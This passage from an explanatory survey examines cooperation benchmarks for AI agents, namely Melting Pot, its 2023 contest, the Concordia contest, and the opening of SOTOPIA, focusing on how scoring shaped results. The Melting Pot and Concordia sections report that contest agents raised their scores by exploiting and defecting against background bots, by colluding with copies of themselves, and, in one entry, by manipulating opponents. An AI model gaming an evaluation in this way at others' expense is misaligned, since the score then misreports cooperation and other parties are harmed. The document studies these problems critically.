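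There seem to be two main reasons. In competitive games, the bots may be too strong for a beginner to learn anything from, whereas agents in self-play start with opponents as weak as themselves. In games that need cooperation, the exploiters' selfishness makes it harder for them to learn to cooperate. For example, in Clean Up's scenario 1, where the bots free-ride, four selfish learners are unlikely to discover that they should all clean.

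When the exploiter fails, the best score among the tested agents becomes the top of the scale. Suppose the random agent and the exploiter each collect 2 apples, the best tested agent collects 3, and a good team could collect 20. The best tested agent then gets a perfect score for collecting one more apple than the random agent.

Random play does not always mark the bottom of the scale, either. In scenario 0 of Collaborative Cooking, the random agent came first. The bots were competent cooks, and the random agent mostly stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. That result is arguably correct, since an agent that cannot help should avoid interfering.

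In Coins, the random agent did so badly that the other agents' normalised scores were high. Returns are normally around zero when both players defect and strongly positive when they cooperate, but the random agent's return was a large negative number. If the random agent's return is −100 and the best agent's is 10, an agent that gets 0 by defecting has a normalised score of 100/110, or 0.91. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw that none had learned to cooperate.

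### The contest

In 2023 DeepMind researchers and others ran a contest on the suite at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes its aim as progress in cooperative intelligence, informally defined as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. The organizers chose four substrates: Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and Territory: Rooms, in which nine players claim walls by painting them.

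The contest had three phases:

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

Entrants could use the public scenarios however they liked, including for training, which the original protocol forbids. During the ten-day practice phase, they saw their scores on 12 held-out scenarios and could revise their agents. For the final, each team chose up to three of its existing submissions, and the best one counted. The 12 scenarios made up almost a quarter of the final test, so teams had already received some feedback on that part, though they never saw the code for its bots.

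The organisers normalised each submission's focal per-capita return using the baselines' best and worst scores, then averaged the results across scenarios and substrates. A score above 1 meant a submission had beaten the best baseline. The teams' 95% confidence intervals overlapped little, so the ranking was statistically reliable. It also held when Trivedi and colleagues discarded the best and worst quarters of the episodes, although the gaps between teams shrank.

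### How the winners won

The winning team, Marlshmallows, used no machine learning in its agents. It wrote a separate program for each substrate and refined each one based on its scores. Another team in the top six, monkey_king, also wrote rules by hand. Other strong entries used reinforcement learning, often with extra rewards tailored to each game.

In the winner's Clean Up program, focal agents first identify each other by walking to the west wall and lining up side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners, and the others in the line eat apples for the rest of the episode. The cleaners may switch to eating when they see no more dirt or see enough other players in the water. This avoids Melting Pot's penalty for fixed jobs, because identical programs can assign the jobs once they have found each other.

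In Territory: Rooms, each agent opens with a set routine of turning and firing its painting beam. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, the agent treats it as a background player and later tries to zap it and take its walls. The bots had no way of knowing this signal, so the roll call let focal agents cooperate with copies of themselves while treating strangers differently. In a video of one episode, Trivedi and colleagues saw two focal agents eliminate the only bot and then share the territory peacefully.

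The score counted only the focal agents' returns, so it rewarded exploiting the bots. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 points each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting against a bot that always cooperates therefore raises the focal return from 3 to 5, even though it lowers the total from 6 to 5. Entrants understood this incentive. MeltingTeam, which used reinforcement learning, thought it ideal to cooperate with focal agents and defect against the bots, but it trained pure cooperators because it could not reliably tell the two groups apart.

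Trivedi and colleagues report that teams with high focal returns often left the background bots with low returns, particularly when their agents followed hand-written rules. The researchers had not expected learning agents to exploit the distinction between focal and background players, and they admit they hadn't considered hand-coded agents.

The top two teams also did very well in some substrates and very badly in others. The contest winner's Prisoner's Dilemma agents collected red resources, which stand for defection, and took green ones only when they saw no red. They did not try to spare their teammates. By the organisers' analysis, the winner was among the weakest of eight selected entries in this game.

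### Inferring abilities from scores

A single average can't show whether an entry won through cooperation or something else. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out using *measurement layouts*, statistical models that infer an agent's abilities from its scores on tasks with known demands. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 final scenarios for the presence or absence of 16 demands, such as reciprocity or following a convention. Some labels, such as "teaching" and "sanctioning", were duplicates because they applied to the same scenarios. Tešić and colleagues dropped these duplicates and any demand whose presence was not associated with lower scores, which left seven.

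They fitted the model separately to each entry. It gives the entry an ability *θ*ⱼ between 0 and 1 for each demand *j*, and a "base chance" *ρ* that applies when a demand is absent. For each scenario *i*, every demand contributes a factor:

*λ*ᵢⱼ = *θ*ⱼ if demand *j* is present, and *ρ* if it is absent

The expected score is the product of the seven factors, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. Tešić and colleagues rescaled the observed scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them over blocks of five episodes. These averages scatter around the expected score, and the fitting procedure estimates the abilities and base chance that best explain them.

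The predictions were moderately good. For most entries they beat guessing the entry's average score and were about as accurate as a linear regression, while two more-flexible methods did slightly better. For several entries neither the layouts nor the other methods predicted much, and Tešić and colleagues interpret the ability profiles only where the layout explained more than 25% of the variation in scores. The test was also fairly easy, because they split the five-episode blocks into 80% for fitting and 20% for testing, so nearly every test block came from a scenario the model had already seen. The results therefore don't establish how well the model would predict scores on new scenarios.

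The highest-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring entries appeared better at reciprocity and at following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that top entries were more likely to do well in scenarios that did not call for prosocial abilities. Citing the contest report, they say the winner was hand-coded for each substrate, and they suggest it may have specialised in situations where cooperation brought little advantage. They add that several learning-based entries had similarly high base chances, so hand-coding can't be the whole explanation.

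Putting their published estimates into the formula gives a clearer idea of what the model implies. The table compares one of the winner's entries with one from Team 5, for scenarios with at most one demand:

| Demand present | Winner's expected score | Team 5's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Being a visitor | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Following a convention | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Reciprocity | 0.14 | 0.18 |

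The winner's expected score halves when a scenario requires reciprocity, while Team 5's falls much less. This fits what is known of the winner's code, since an agent that defects by default will do badly against bots that keep punishing defection. But the winner did better as a visitor than in scenarios with no demands.

The base chance is weaker evidence than it looks. Tešić and colleagues describe it as the probability of success when no demands are present, but in their formula that probability is *ρ*⁷, so the winner's base chance of 0.84 corresponds to an expected score of 0.29. Most demands are absent from most scenarios, so *ρ* also enters nearly every prediction several times, and an entry that scores well overall will get a high base chance whether or not it avoids cooperation. They also kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, so the lower scores found when those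 demands are present are partly a result of that selection. They mention general competence as a possible explanation. The model is much better evidence that high scores did not require reciprocity than that the winners sought out scenarios without it.

### Bots, scenarios or averages?

Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final scenarios were too similar to the public ones. Hand-tuned programs should have struggled if the held-out bots had been different enough from the public bots. The similarity would explain why tricks refined on the public bots still worked in the final, but not why those tricks left the bots worse off.

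The choice of scenarios mattered more for that. Two of the four public scenarios in Territory: Rooms feature bots that do nothing, so a focal agent can take their walls without risk. But several Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios have bots that stop cooperating for good after one or more defections, and this was the game in which the winner did badly. The organisers had limited the contest to scenarios where an agent *can* promote social welfare while reaching its goals, but they would have needed scenarios where it *must* do so to reach them, or at least where doing so earns the highest score.

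The averages were probably the biggest problem. Within a scenario, the score leaves out the bots' returns, so harming the bots does not lower it. Agapiou and colleagues decided against scoring everyone's total return across the whole suite because that total is always zero in zero-sum games. But the contest used only mixed-motive games, so this objection did not apply, and the organisers already had the bots' returns from the same runs.

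Averaging across substrates then hid poor results in individual games. Normalised scores have no upper limit and can be very large where the baselines were poor. If the baselines in one substrate range from 5 to 10 points and a hand-written program gets 30, its score is (30 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 5. If it scores only 0.2 in each of three other substrates, it still averages 1.4 and beats a team that scores 1.2 in all four. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that ranking by substrate would have stopped teams from winning this way, and that several measures of social welfare would have discouraged antisocial play. Neither change requires new bots, but better scenarios would still help, because a welfare measure can't show how an agent responds to retaliation if no bot retaliates.

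### Results since the contest

More recent papers often borrow Melting Pot's games but use their own scoring or player numbers, which makes progress hard to track. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports a normalised return of exactly 100% for its new method and exactly 0% for an older algorithm in each of Clean Up, a cooking game and a repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky. The scale apparently runs from the worst to the best method in the comparison. If so, 100% in Clean Up means only that the new method beat the others, not that it solved the game. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses a two-player version of a mining game and cautions that the results are not directly comparable with those from its other test games, because the mining game relies on the official bots.

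In an early test of language models in the same games, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) translated Commons Harvest into text for agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (*Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*). The agents were inclined to cooperate but struggled to do so effectively.

Smaller models can fail before cooperation becomes an issue. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, had seven copies of a 4-billion-parameter model play Clean Up by choosing one basic action at a time. In 5,250 decisions, the model fired its cleaning beam 95.8% of the time and otherwise did nothing. It never turned to face the dirt and earned no reward. A selfish free rider would also have left the river dirty, so we can't tell from the return alone whether an agent is uncooperative or can't aim.

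Mao and Perrault then let the models choose from a menu of larger actions, such as "clean the nearest dirt", while ordinary software handled the movement. After training, the models played competently in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a cooking game. But in one kitchen, the team earned a high reward even though one agent did all the work. In Commons Harvest, the agents became much better at preserving the apple patches, but their reward barely rose. In Clean Up, they split into cleaners and eaters. They developed this division of labour by training together, so Melting Pot's independent draws of agents would be a hard test for it.

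Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenSocialJax* that frontier models can handle more. They tested eight recent language models in versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest whose rules change. In the new Clean Up, agents must discover which ordered pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. There are 16 possible pairs and seven cleaning effects, so the software can assign the effects in 16!/9!, or 57,657,600, ways. It picks one assignment and one map, and keeps them for five trials of up to 400 steps. Agents can't talk, but they carry notes from one trial to the next.

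Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games, and its return in Clean Up jumped after the first trial and stayed high. Several other models improved in the second trial and then got worse again. Learning the rules did not reliably sustain cooperation, since fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning. In the harvest game, every team eventually used up the shared apples, even though the strongest model had written about the dilemma in its notes. When Guo and colleagues mixed different models in one team, a single cooperative agent could keep the river clean by giving up some of its own reward, but it could not stop the apples from running out.

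Entrants in the 2023 contest knew the rules and had to cope with unfamiliar bots, whereas the agents in these tests face unfamiliar rules, and in the main experiment their co-players are four copies of themselves. Hidden rules should make it harder to win with a program like Marlshmallows', which depended on knowing each game in advance. Trivedi and colleagues had already suggested that less transparent rules would favour trained agents over hand-written ones. But the main experiment covers only three configurations per game for each model, and without a fixed background population it can't show how a model would treat a stranger who always cooperates.

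## The Concordia Contest: fixed scenarios in a world made of text

Concordia is a software library released in 2023 by a DeepMind team that included several of the researchers who worked on Melting Pot. Unlike Melting Pot's players, who cannot talk, its agents do almost everything by writing sentences. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) presents the library as a tool for building simulated societies, for social science and for trying out digital services on simulated users. In 2024, a contest at the NeurIPS conference used Concordia to test how well language-model agents cooperate with strangers, and borrowed much of its protocol from Melting Pot.

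### A world with a game master

In tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, players say what their characters try to do, and a game master tells them what happens. In Concordia, the game master is a program, usually driven by a language model. An agent writes what it is trying to do in plain English ("Alex makes breakfast"), and the game master decides how the attempt turns out. One example world in the Concordia library is a small town holding an election, where some agents run for mayor and another runs a smear campaign against a candidate. The designer doesn't have to program the effect of every rumour, because the game master's language model can work out what plausibly follows from each one.

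The game master repeatedly determines the state of the world, what event results from an agent's attempted action, what the players observe of that event, and how it changes the *grounded variables*. These are the quantities that the designer wants tracked exactly, such as money, possessions or votes. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider updating these variables the most important of the four jobs. In an economic simulation, for example, the game master might stop an agent from spending more money than it has.

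Each agent has a searchable memory log like those in Smallville. Between the log and the decision sit *components*, each of which writes a short statement about one aspect of the agent, such as its current plan. A component can call the language model or run ordinary code. A hunger component, for instance, can simply count calories. With **z** for the current statements of all the components, the agent's attempted action *a* is

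*a* ~ *p*( · | *f*ₐ(**z**))

where *f*ₐ is the function that arranges the statements into a prompt, *p* is the language model's probability distribution over possible texts, and ~ means "is a random draw from". The game master works in almost the same way. It has its own memory and its own components, whose statements **g** describe the world, and it produces an event *e*:

*e* ~ *p*( · | *f*ₑ(**g**), *a*)

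So what happens in the world is also a random draw from a language model, except where the designer's code constrains it.

### One turn of Haggling

In Haggling, one of the contest's settings, two to four merchants in Fruitville bargain over the price of fruit. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) includes some of the lines that one entry produced as Maeve Parsnipvale, who is selling bruised apples to Linnea. It doesn't include the game master's part, which here follows the library's general design.

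The turn starts with an *observation*, in which the game master tells Maeve that Linnea has offered one coin per apple. The software adds the observation to Maeve's memory, and her components then update. A common set of components produces answers to three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this? The software puts the answers into a prompt, and the language model writes Maeve's *attempted action*. She objects that one coin is a bit low and asks, "How about one and a quarter each?"

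The game master turns this into an *event*, perhaps "Maeve offers Linnea the apples for 1.25 coins each", stores it, and sends Linnea an observation of it. Linnea then takes her turn. If she accepts, the game master records a sale and moves the coins and the apples.

In the last step, a reward model based on a language model turned the contest's outcomes into scores, using rules specific to each setting. Suppose, for illustration, that Maeve sells ten apples and her score is her profit. Earlier in the conversation she said that she had paid two coins apiece. If this is true, she has lost 7.50 coins. If she was bluffing and paid one coin apiece, she has made 2.50. The conversation doesn't show which is true, so the designer has to set the cost separately to determine the score. Smith and colleagues asked a language model to summarise Maeve's behaviour, and it described the result as a "pragmatic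 agreement", which would be too favourable if she had lost money.

### What later versions changed

The contest ran on version 1.8.9 of the library. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind releases Concordia library v2.0*, the next major version introduced "prefabs", simplified how agents use memory, and made it easier to save a simulation's state. Prefabs are ready-made sets of components that a designer can copy and modify. Saved states should make tests easier to repeat, since a designer could start many runs from the same moment.

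*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the new design in more detail. The game master is now built from interchangeable components, as agents are, and a separate *engine* determines who acts when. Agents can act simultaneously (as traders submitting orders might), take turns (as in a conversation), or act whenever they like (as on social media). Designers can let the game master improvise freely, bind it closely to hard-coded rules, or choose anything in between.

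They also distinguish three kinds of user. An Evaluationist wants to compare AI systems and needs balanced starting conditions and reproducible outcomes. A Dramatist wants a good story and may prefer a satisfying outcome to a consistent procedure. A Simulationist wants a faithful model of some real process. All three can use the same library, so building a world in Concordia doesn't make it a test. For that, the designer has to configure the game master as a referee that follows the rules even when breaking them would improve the story.

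### Five dilemmas and one small model

The contest's organisers came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation in AI, and from DeepMind and several universities. They chose five substrates:

| Substrate | What the players do | Where their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then choose moves in small games such as Prisoner's Dilemma | Betraying a partner can pay |
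| Pub Coordination | Choose a pub, when some may be closed | Friends want to meet but prefer different pubs |
| Haggling | Negotiate the price of fruit | Both sides gain from a sale, but each wants a better price |
| Labor Collective Action | Strike or go to work, over several days | A strike helps everyone, but strikers give up wages |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders | Elders must satisfy their own villagers as well as each other |

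The organisers generated scenarios from each substrate by changing the time, the place and the number of players. This variation helps because small differences in wording can change a language model's answers, as Vezhnevets and colleagues had pointed out in 2023. They had therefore recommended sampling from a range of details that ought not to matter. They also warned against asking a language model to play Prisoner's Dilemma directly, because its training data includes countless papers about the game. They said many researchers accept such an experiment if a different story partly hides the game. A strike or a village alliance probably hides it better than the Reality Show, where the small games are still fairly recognisable.

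The organisers also wrote the co-players, basing them on familiar patterns of human behaviour. Some were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. As in Melting Pot, the tested agents were the majority in resident scenarios and the minority in visitor scenarios. Cooperation was possible with most co-players, but the organisers included uncooperative ones in some of the final scenarios to test whether agents could adapt when they had nothing to gain from cooperating.

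Each copy of an agent started with its own life history, including memories, personality traits and a social position, and entrants couldn't design for any particular one. Smith and colleagues call this a "veil of ignorance", after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it. Entrants also had to submit a single agent for all the scenarios. This rule would have excluded the winning entry in the 2023 Melting Pot contest, which used a separate program for each game.

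All agents ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. Entrants submitted only the *scaffolding*, the code around the model that decides what to store, calculate and put into the prompt. Smith and colleagues write the agent's policy as

*π* = LLM(*f*(*o*))

where *o* is what the agent observes and *f* is the scaffolding. A limit on the number of model calls per step prevented entrants from winning by calling the model more often. The arrangement kept costs down and removed the choice of model as an explanation for differences between entries. It also means that the results compare ways of directing one model, and say little about which models cooperate better.

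During a two-month development phase, entrants could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The final test used 14 held-out scenarios, which put new characters and circumstances into the same five substrates. Entrants could therefore prepare for a general type of situation, such as a strike, but not for the details of the one in the test.

### Can an agent's own return stand for cooperation?

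The Melting Pot contest had shown that agents can get high returns by exploiting their co-players. The Concordia organisers tried to prevent this by choosing only *cooperation-eliciting* settings, in which an agent does well if and only if it takes the available opportunities for mutual gain. Smith and colleagues say that defecting could benefit an agent in the short term but typically lowered both social welfare and the agent's own score. If this holds, an agent's own return is a reasonable measure of its cooperation, and nobody has to decide how to weigh one player's welfare against another's.

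Whether a scenario rewards cooperation depends on the co-players as much as on the substrate. Suppose five workers each earn 1 coin for a day's work, and if at least three of them strike, all five get a bonus of 2 coins. If exactly two others strike, the tested agent gets 2 coins by joining them and 1 by working, so it should join. If all four others strike, it still gets 2 by joining but 3 by working, so the scenario rewards free riding. A designer could fix this with conditional co-players, who refuse to strike the day after someone fails to join them, provided the scenario lasts long enough for this to matter.

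Haggling has a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose an apple costs the seller 1 coin and is worth 3 to the buyer. Any sale between those prices creates a joint gain of 2 coins, which the price divides between them. A mild seller who always sells at 1.50 earns 0.50 per negotiation. A tough seller who insists on 2.75 and fails to sell four times out of ten earns 0.6 × 1.75, or 1.05. The tough seller scores about twice as much, although its negotiations create an average joint gain of 1.20, compared with 2 for the mild seller. The "only if" part of the assumption therefore fails whenever a player can do well by taking a larger share of a smaller total. The contest's payoffs may differ from these, but wherever price affects profit, the return also measures hard bargaining.

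The organisers' definitions are also looser than the assumption. The contest call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*, defines cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and announces a ranking by average returns. In the formal protocol, Smith and colleagues base the score on the proportion of players who adopt jointly cooperative strategies. This score would measure cooperation more directly, but they say the contest's scores are based on individual returns.

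As evidence that returns tracked cooperation, Smith and colleagues report that agents with higher returns also got higher ratings for traits such as fairness and empathy from a language model that read their logs. This gives the claim some support, since an agent that won by bullying should have been rated poorly for fairness. But these ratings depend mainly on what an agent said, and Maeve's summary suggests that politeness can raise them. The organisers could have checked more directly by comparing each agent's return with what its co-players earned, as the Melting Pot organisers did after their contest.

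At least one team, which built peace_agent, didn't accept the contest's premise. The team describes the contest as a "zero-sum competitive environment" and says that its agent tried to manipulate opponents by repeating their stated actions in altered form. The published rankings list no entry under that name, so it is unclear how well this worked.

Two other entries tried to recognise copies of themselves, as the Melting Pot winner had done by lining up at the west wall. Sherlock looked for potential colluders and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent used a clone detector to help identical agents cooperate. In the first phase, Sherlock finished 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th. These rankings are weak evidence about the method, because both agents did other things too, but a recognition signal is presumably harder to send through a small language model and a game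 master than through a fixed sequence of moves on a map.

### The scores

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The average score was 0.426, with a standard error of 0.005, on a scale where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest score theoretically possible in each scenario. Unlike Melting Pot's scale, this one does not depend on how well particular baseline agents played. But an agent may not be able to reach the maximum score by cooperating. In the apple example, the seller's maximum is the entire gain of 2 coins. If no sale counts as 0, two merchants who always reach a deal and split the gain equally would each score only 0.5. An average of 0.426 may therefore be better than it sounds, at least in Haggling. Averages varied widely between scenarios, reaching nearly 0.9 in one.

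Smith and colleagues compared the entries with a preset agent called rational_agent, and only five did significantly better. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest*, the organisers' own summary, reports that 15 of the 25 submissions beat the highest baseline. Fifteen entries do rank above rational_agent in the first-phase table, but for ten of them the lead was too small to be reliable. Most of the clever scaffolding apparently made little difference or made results worse.

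Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they expected it to require. Agents did worse in settings labelled with persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour or coordination, each of which lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Smith and colleagues also fitted measurement layouts, the kind of model used to infer abilities from the Melting Pot scores. In these models, persuasion was the main ability separating the best entries from the baseline, and the lowest-scoring entries were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

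The lower scores show that the organisers were good at predicting which settings would be difficult. Smith and colleagues take them as a sign that the test measures cooperation, which is a somewhat different claim. In the published list of substrates, every substrate except Haggling is labelled for persuasion, but only the Reality Show is labelled for convention following and only Pub Coordination for coordination. A low score that looks like trouble with conventions could therefore come from anything else particular to the Reality Show, such as having to work out payoffs for several different games. Some of the skills that the organisers promised to test in the contest call, including promise-keeping and partner choice, have no label, so the analysis can't show how agents did at them.

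There are further reasons not to read the scores as a limit on what language-model agents can do. Gemma sometimes produced no relevant output, and entrants complained that agents said one thing and then did another. In the results, a worker who promises to strike and then goes to work seems to have betrayed the others, even if the model just lost track of the plan. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have results for only one model, and that 14 scenarios cover only a small part of the situations in which agents might need to cooperate.

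Several participants also reported that their agents scored much higher in the development phase than in the final test. Smith and colleagues suspect overfitting to the public scenarios, which is plausible because many of the 878 submission attempts came from teams that watched the leaderboard and adjusted their agents. But participants also said that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest, which disrupted earlier comparisons and may explain some of the drop.

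### New co-players, new order

In the first phase of the final evaluation, the entries faced co-players written by the organisers. The five best entries and rational_agent then played with one another, and the ranking changed a great deal.

The main ranking in both phases used Elo ratings, which come from chess. An agent gains points when it does better than another agent and loses points when it does worse. On the usual Elo scale, an agent rated *D* points above another should come out ahead with a probability of

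1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

MegaMind led the first phase with 1588 Elo points, and taehun_cgcal was fourth with 1564. The 24-point difference corresponds to a 53% chance of MegaMind doing better. Its 111-point lead over rational_agent corresponds to a 65% chance. Smith and colleagues note that Elo can be unstable when differences are small, so they also ranked the agents with three voting rules, which treat the results like ballots in an election.

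*Copeland's method* counts how many rivals an agent beats in a majority of direct comparisons. *Ranked Pairs* accepts these majorities in order from most to least decisive, skipping any that would create a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Iterative Maximal Lotteries* finds the agent, or the random mix of agents, that no alternative would beat on average, puts it at the top, and repeats this with the rest. The table shows where each method placed the six finalists, with "=" for ties. In the final, all three voting rules gave the same order.

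| Agent | First phase: Elo | Maximal Lotteries | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Final: Elo | Final: voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= | 6 | 4 |
| fluffyagent | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| super_agent | 3 | 2 | 6 | 1= | 4 | 5 |
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 4 | 2= | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 16 | 15= | 14= | 14 | 5 | 6 |

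MegaMind had a perfect Copeland score of 25 in the first phase, so it beat every other agent, including taehun_cgcal, in a majority of comparisons. In the final, taehun_cgcal beat all five of its rivals and ranked above MegaMind. The most obvious change between the two phases was which agents they played with.

Whether MegaMind did worse than the baseline depends on the scoring method. By Elo it came last, with 1433 points to rational_agent's 1459. By all three voting rules it came fourth and rational_agent came last. The rankings can differ because Elo largely reflects total wins, while Copeland's method counts only who won each pairing. In a hypothetical final with ten comparisons per pair, MegaMind could beat rational_agent and super_agent 6 to 4 each but lose 9 to 1 to each of the top three, for a total of 15 wins. Rational_agent could lose 6 to 4 to every other finalist and still have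 20 wins. Under every method, taehun_cgcal came first in the final and MegaMind dropped out of the top three.

The agents' designs may explain the change in ranking. MegaMind used whichever of several "expert" personalities seemed best suited to counter its opponents. These personalities may have suited the organisers' stubborn and conditional characters better than they suited other contestants' agents. Taehun Cha's winning agent looked for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit, an approach that seems to depend less on the type of opponent. The third-placed agent rated the potential loss from each possible action from 0 to 10 and chose the action with the lowest expected loss. However, these explanations are easy to come up with in hindsight, and nobody has tested them by removing parts of the agents. The final had only six agents, so a different fifth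 or sixth finalist might have changed the order again.

Smith and colleagues' text and tables disagree in several places. They refer to both five and six finalists, which makes sense if the sixth is the baseline, since rational_agent had come only 16th. They also write that the eventual winner never ranked in the top five in the first phase, but their tables put it fourth by Elo and Maximal Lotteries and joint second by Copeland's method. It ranked eighth by Ranked Pairs and 13th by an experimental method that treats every run as a separate election. Finally, they say that the same three agents were strongest under all ranking methods. This is true of the final but not of the first phase, where only MegaMind made the top three under every method.

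### Is a game master a fixed setting?

In Melting Pot, ordinary code determines whether an apple grows, whereas a Concordia game master determines what happens by generating text, so the same situation can turn out differently the next time. The game master is still fixed in the sense that it follows the same policy in every run, as long as its model, prompts and code stay the same. Smith and colleagues published the contest's code and the submitted agents, and say that others can replicate the results if they use the same language model.

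A fixed game master may still misjudge what an action does. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately language models can simulate an environment, using 400 single steps from 167 software environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. For each step, the model received the complete current state, the action and the program code that carries out the action. It had to predict the message the user would see and every resulting change to the stored data. The researchers then compared its predictions with what the real program did.

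When an action changed nothing, the seven models tested predicted the resulting state correctly at least 97% of the time. Accuracy was much lower when something did change. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, got the new state exactly right in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six, and 4% with seven to twelve. Its messages to the user were more accurate, with 80% and 76.5% exactly right in the first two groups. In Fruitville, the game master could correctly tell Maeve that she has sold her apples but record the wrong number of coins, without anyone in the conversation noticing.

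These figures probably overstate the problem for Concordia. Liu and colleagues required an exact match for the entire state, which in some environments includes things like clock readings that a model may have no way of predicting. They also ran the main test with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. A fruit sale, moreover, involves only a few quantities. But their models could see the program code, whereas a game master often has to judge something with no code behind it, such as whether a speech would calm an angry village, and there is no exact answer to check that judgement against. The contest's model was also much smaller than most of those that Liu and colleagues tested, although a model with 4 billion parameters that they trained specifically for the task predicted the new state more accurately than all seven.

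How much such errors matter depends on whether they are random. If the game master gets one event in fifty wrong, about 18% of runs with ten events contain a mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Random mistakes make scores noisier, but more runs can compensate for that. Systematic mistakes are worse because more runs don't remove them. For example, an agent that writes "Maeve persuades Linnea to pay three coins" has described the outcome as well as the attempt, and a game master might wrongly accept the outcome. If it did so regularly, agents that write this way would gain an advantage. Smith and colleagues don't report how often the contest's game master made either kind of mistake.

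The best remedy, already available in the library, is to leave as little as possible to the language model. A few lines of code can check that a buyer has enough coins, transfer them and calculate the profit. The game master's model then only has to detect that the two merchants have agreed on a price. This works well for Haggling and for votes in a strike, but less well for a village alliance, where the outcome may be mostly vague promises.

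Anyone who reruns the contest on a stronger language model must also decide whether to replace Gemma only in the tested agents or in the co-players and the game master too. Replacing it everywhere changes how the other players and the world respond, so the scores can't be compared with those from 2024. Replacing it only in the tested agents keeps the comparison fair, but a much more capable negotiator then depends on a small 2024 model to understand its proposals. This option seems better for measuring progress, while replacing Gemma everywhere seems better for finding out how a society of current models would behave. Some users already treat the game master as part of the experimental setup. *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source* (2026), from researchers at the United Nations University, releases a tool for building Concordia worlds without programming, along with the exact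 copy of Concordia 2.4.0 behind its results, including two small corrections to the game master.

### What remained of the open world

Within a scenario, agents could propose actions that no designer had listed in advance, which Melting Pot's players could not do. In one State Formation run, a character called Ella meets a dismissive counterpart and suggests postponing the talk of cultural exchange until the villages have agreed on joint patrols. The co-players can respond to such a proposal, remember it and hold her to it later, as far as a 9-billion-parameter model can.

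The contest was stricter about what counted. Smith and colleagues divided the possible strategies in each setting into cooperative and uncooperative ones, following the economist Thomas Schelling's work on situations where everyone chooses between two options. Workers can discuss a strike fund, a rota in which a different group stays home each day, or leaving Fruitville to plant an orchard, and the game master can work these plans into the story. But if the scenario's payoffs depend only on the number of strikers, even the most inventive plan affects them only if it gets more people to strike.

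Concordia's original worlds also did not need balanced dilemmas. In the election town, the smear campaign could fail, backfire or dominate everything else, and the purpose of the simulation was to find out which. The contest's organisers, however, had to know beforehand what cooperation would look like in each setting so that they could score it. That ruled out worlds in which the agents might disagree about whether a strike or an alliance is worth having.

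## SOTOPIA: fixed characters and private goals for conversations

SOTOPIA, a test environment from Carnegie Mellon University, gives each character its own goal and rates how far the character gets with it, so it mostly doesn't need to define cooperation in advance as the Concordia Contest does. *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) fixes a scenario, two characters, their relationship, and a private social goal for each character, such as persuading a romantic partner to stop texting during video calls or selling a BMW for at least $3,400. The players, who can be language models or people, decide what the characters say.

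### One phone and two target prices

In one scenario, someone is selling a new Samsung Galaxy S8 for $650. In the listing, which both players can read, the seller says he bought six for his company, didn't need them, and will take a loss.

The buyer, Giselle Rousseau, is a 21-year-old art student with a private target price of $454. Under the instructions, she gets a bonus for paying less and a penalty for paying significantly more. The seller, Zane Bennett, is a 38-year-old graphic designer with a private target of $610 and a similar bonus and penalty.

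Neither player sees the other's goal. Their relationship determines how much of each other's profile they see. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except secrets. Acquaintances see a name, occupation, pronouns and some public information, and strangers see nothing.

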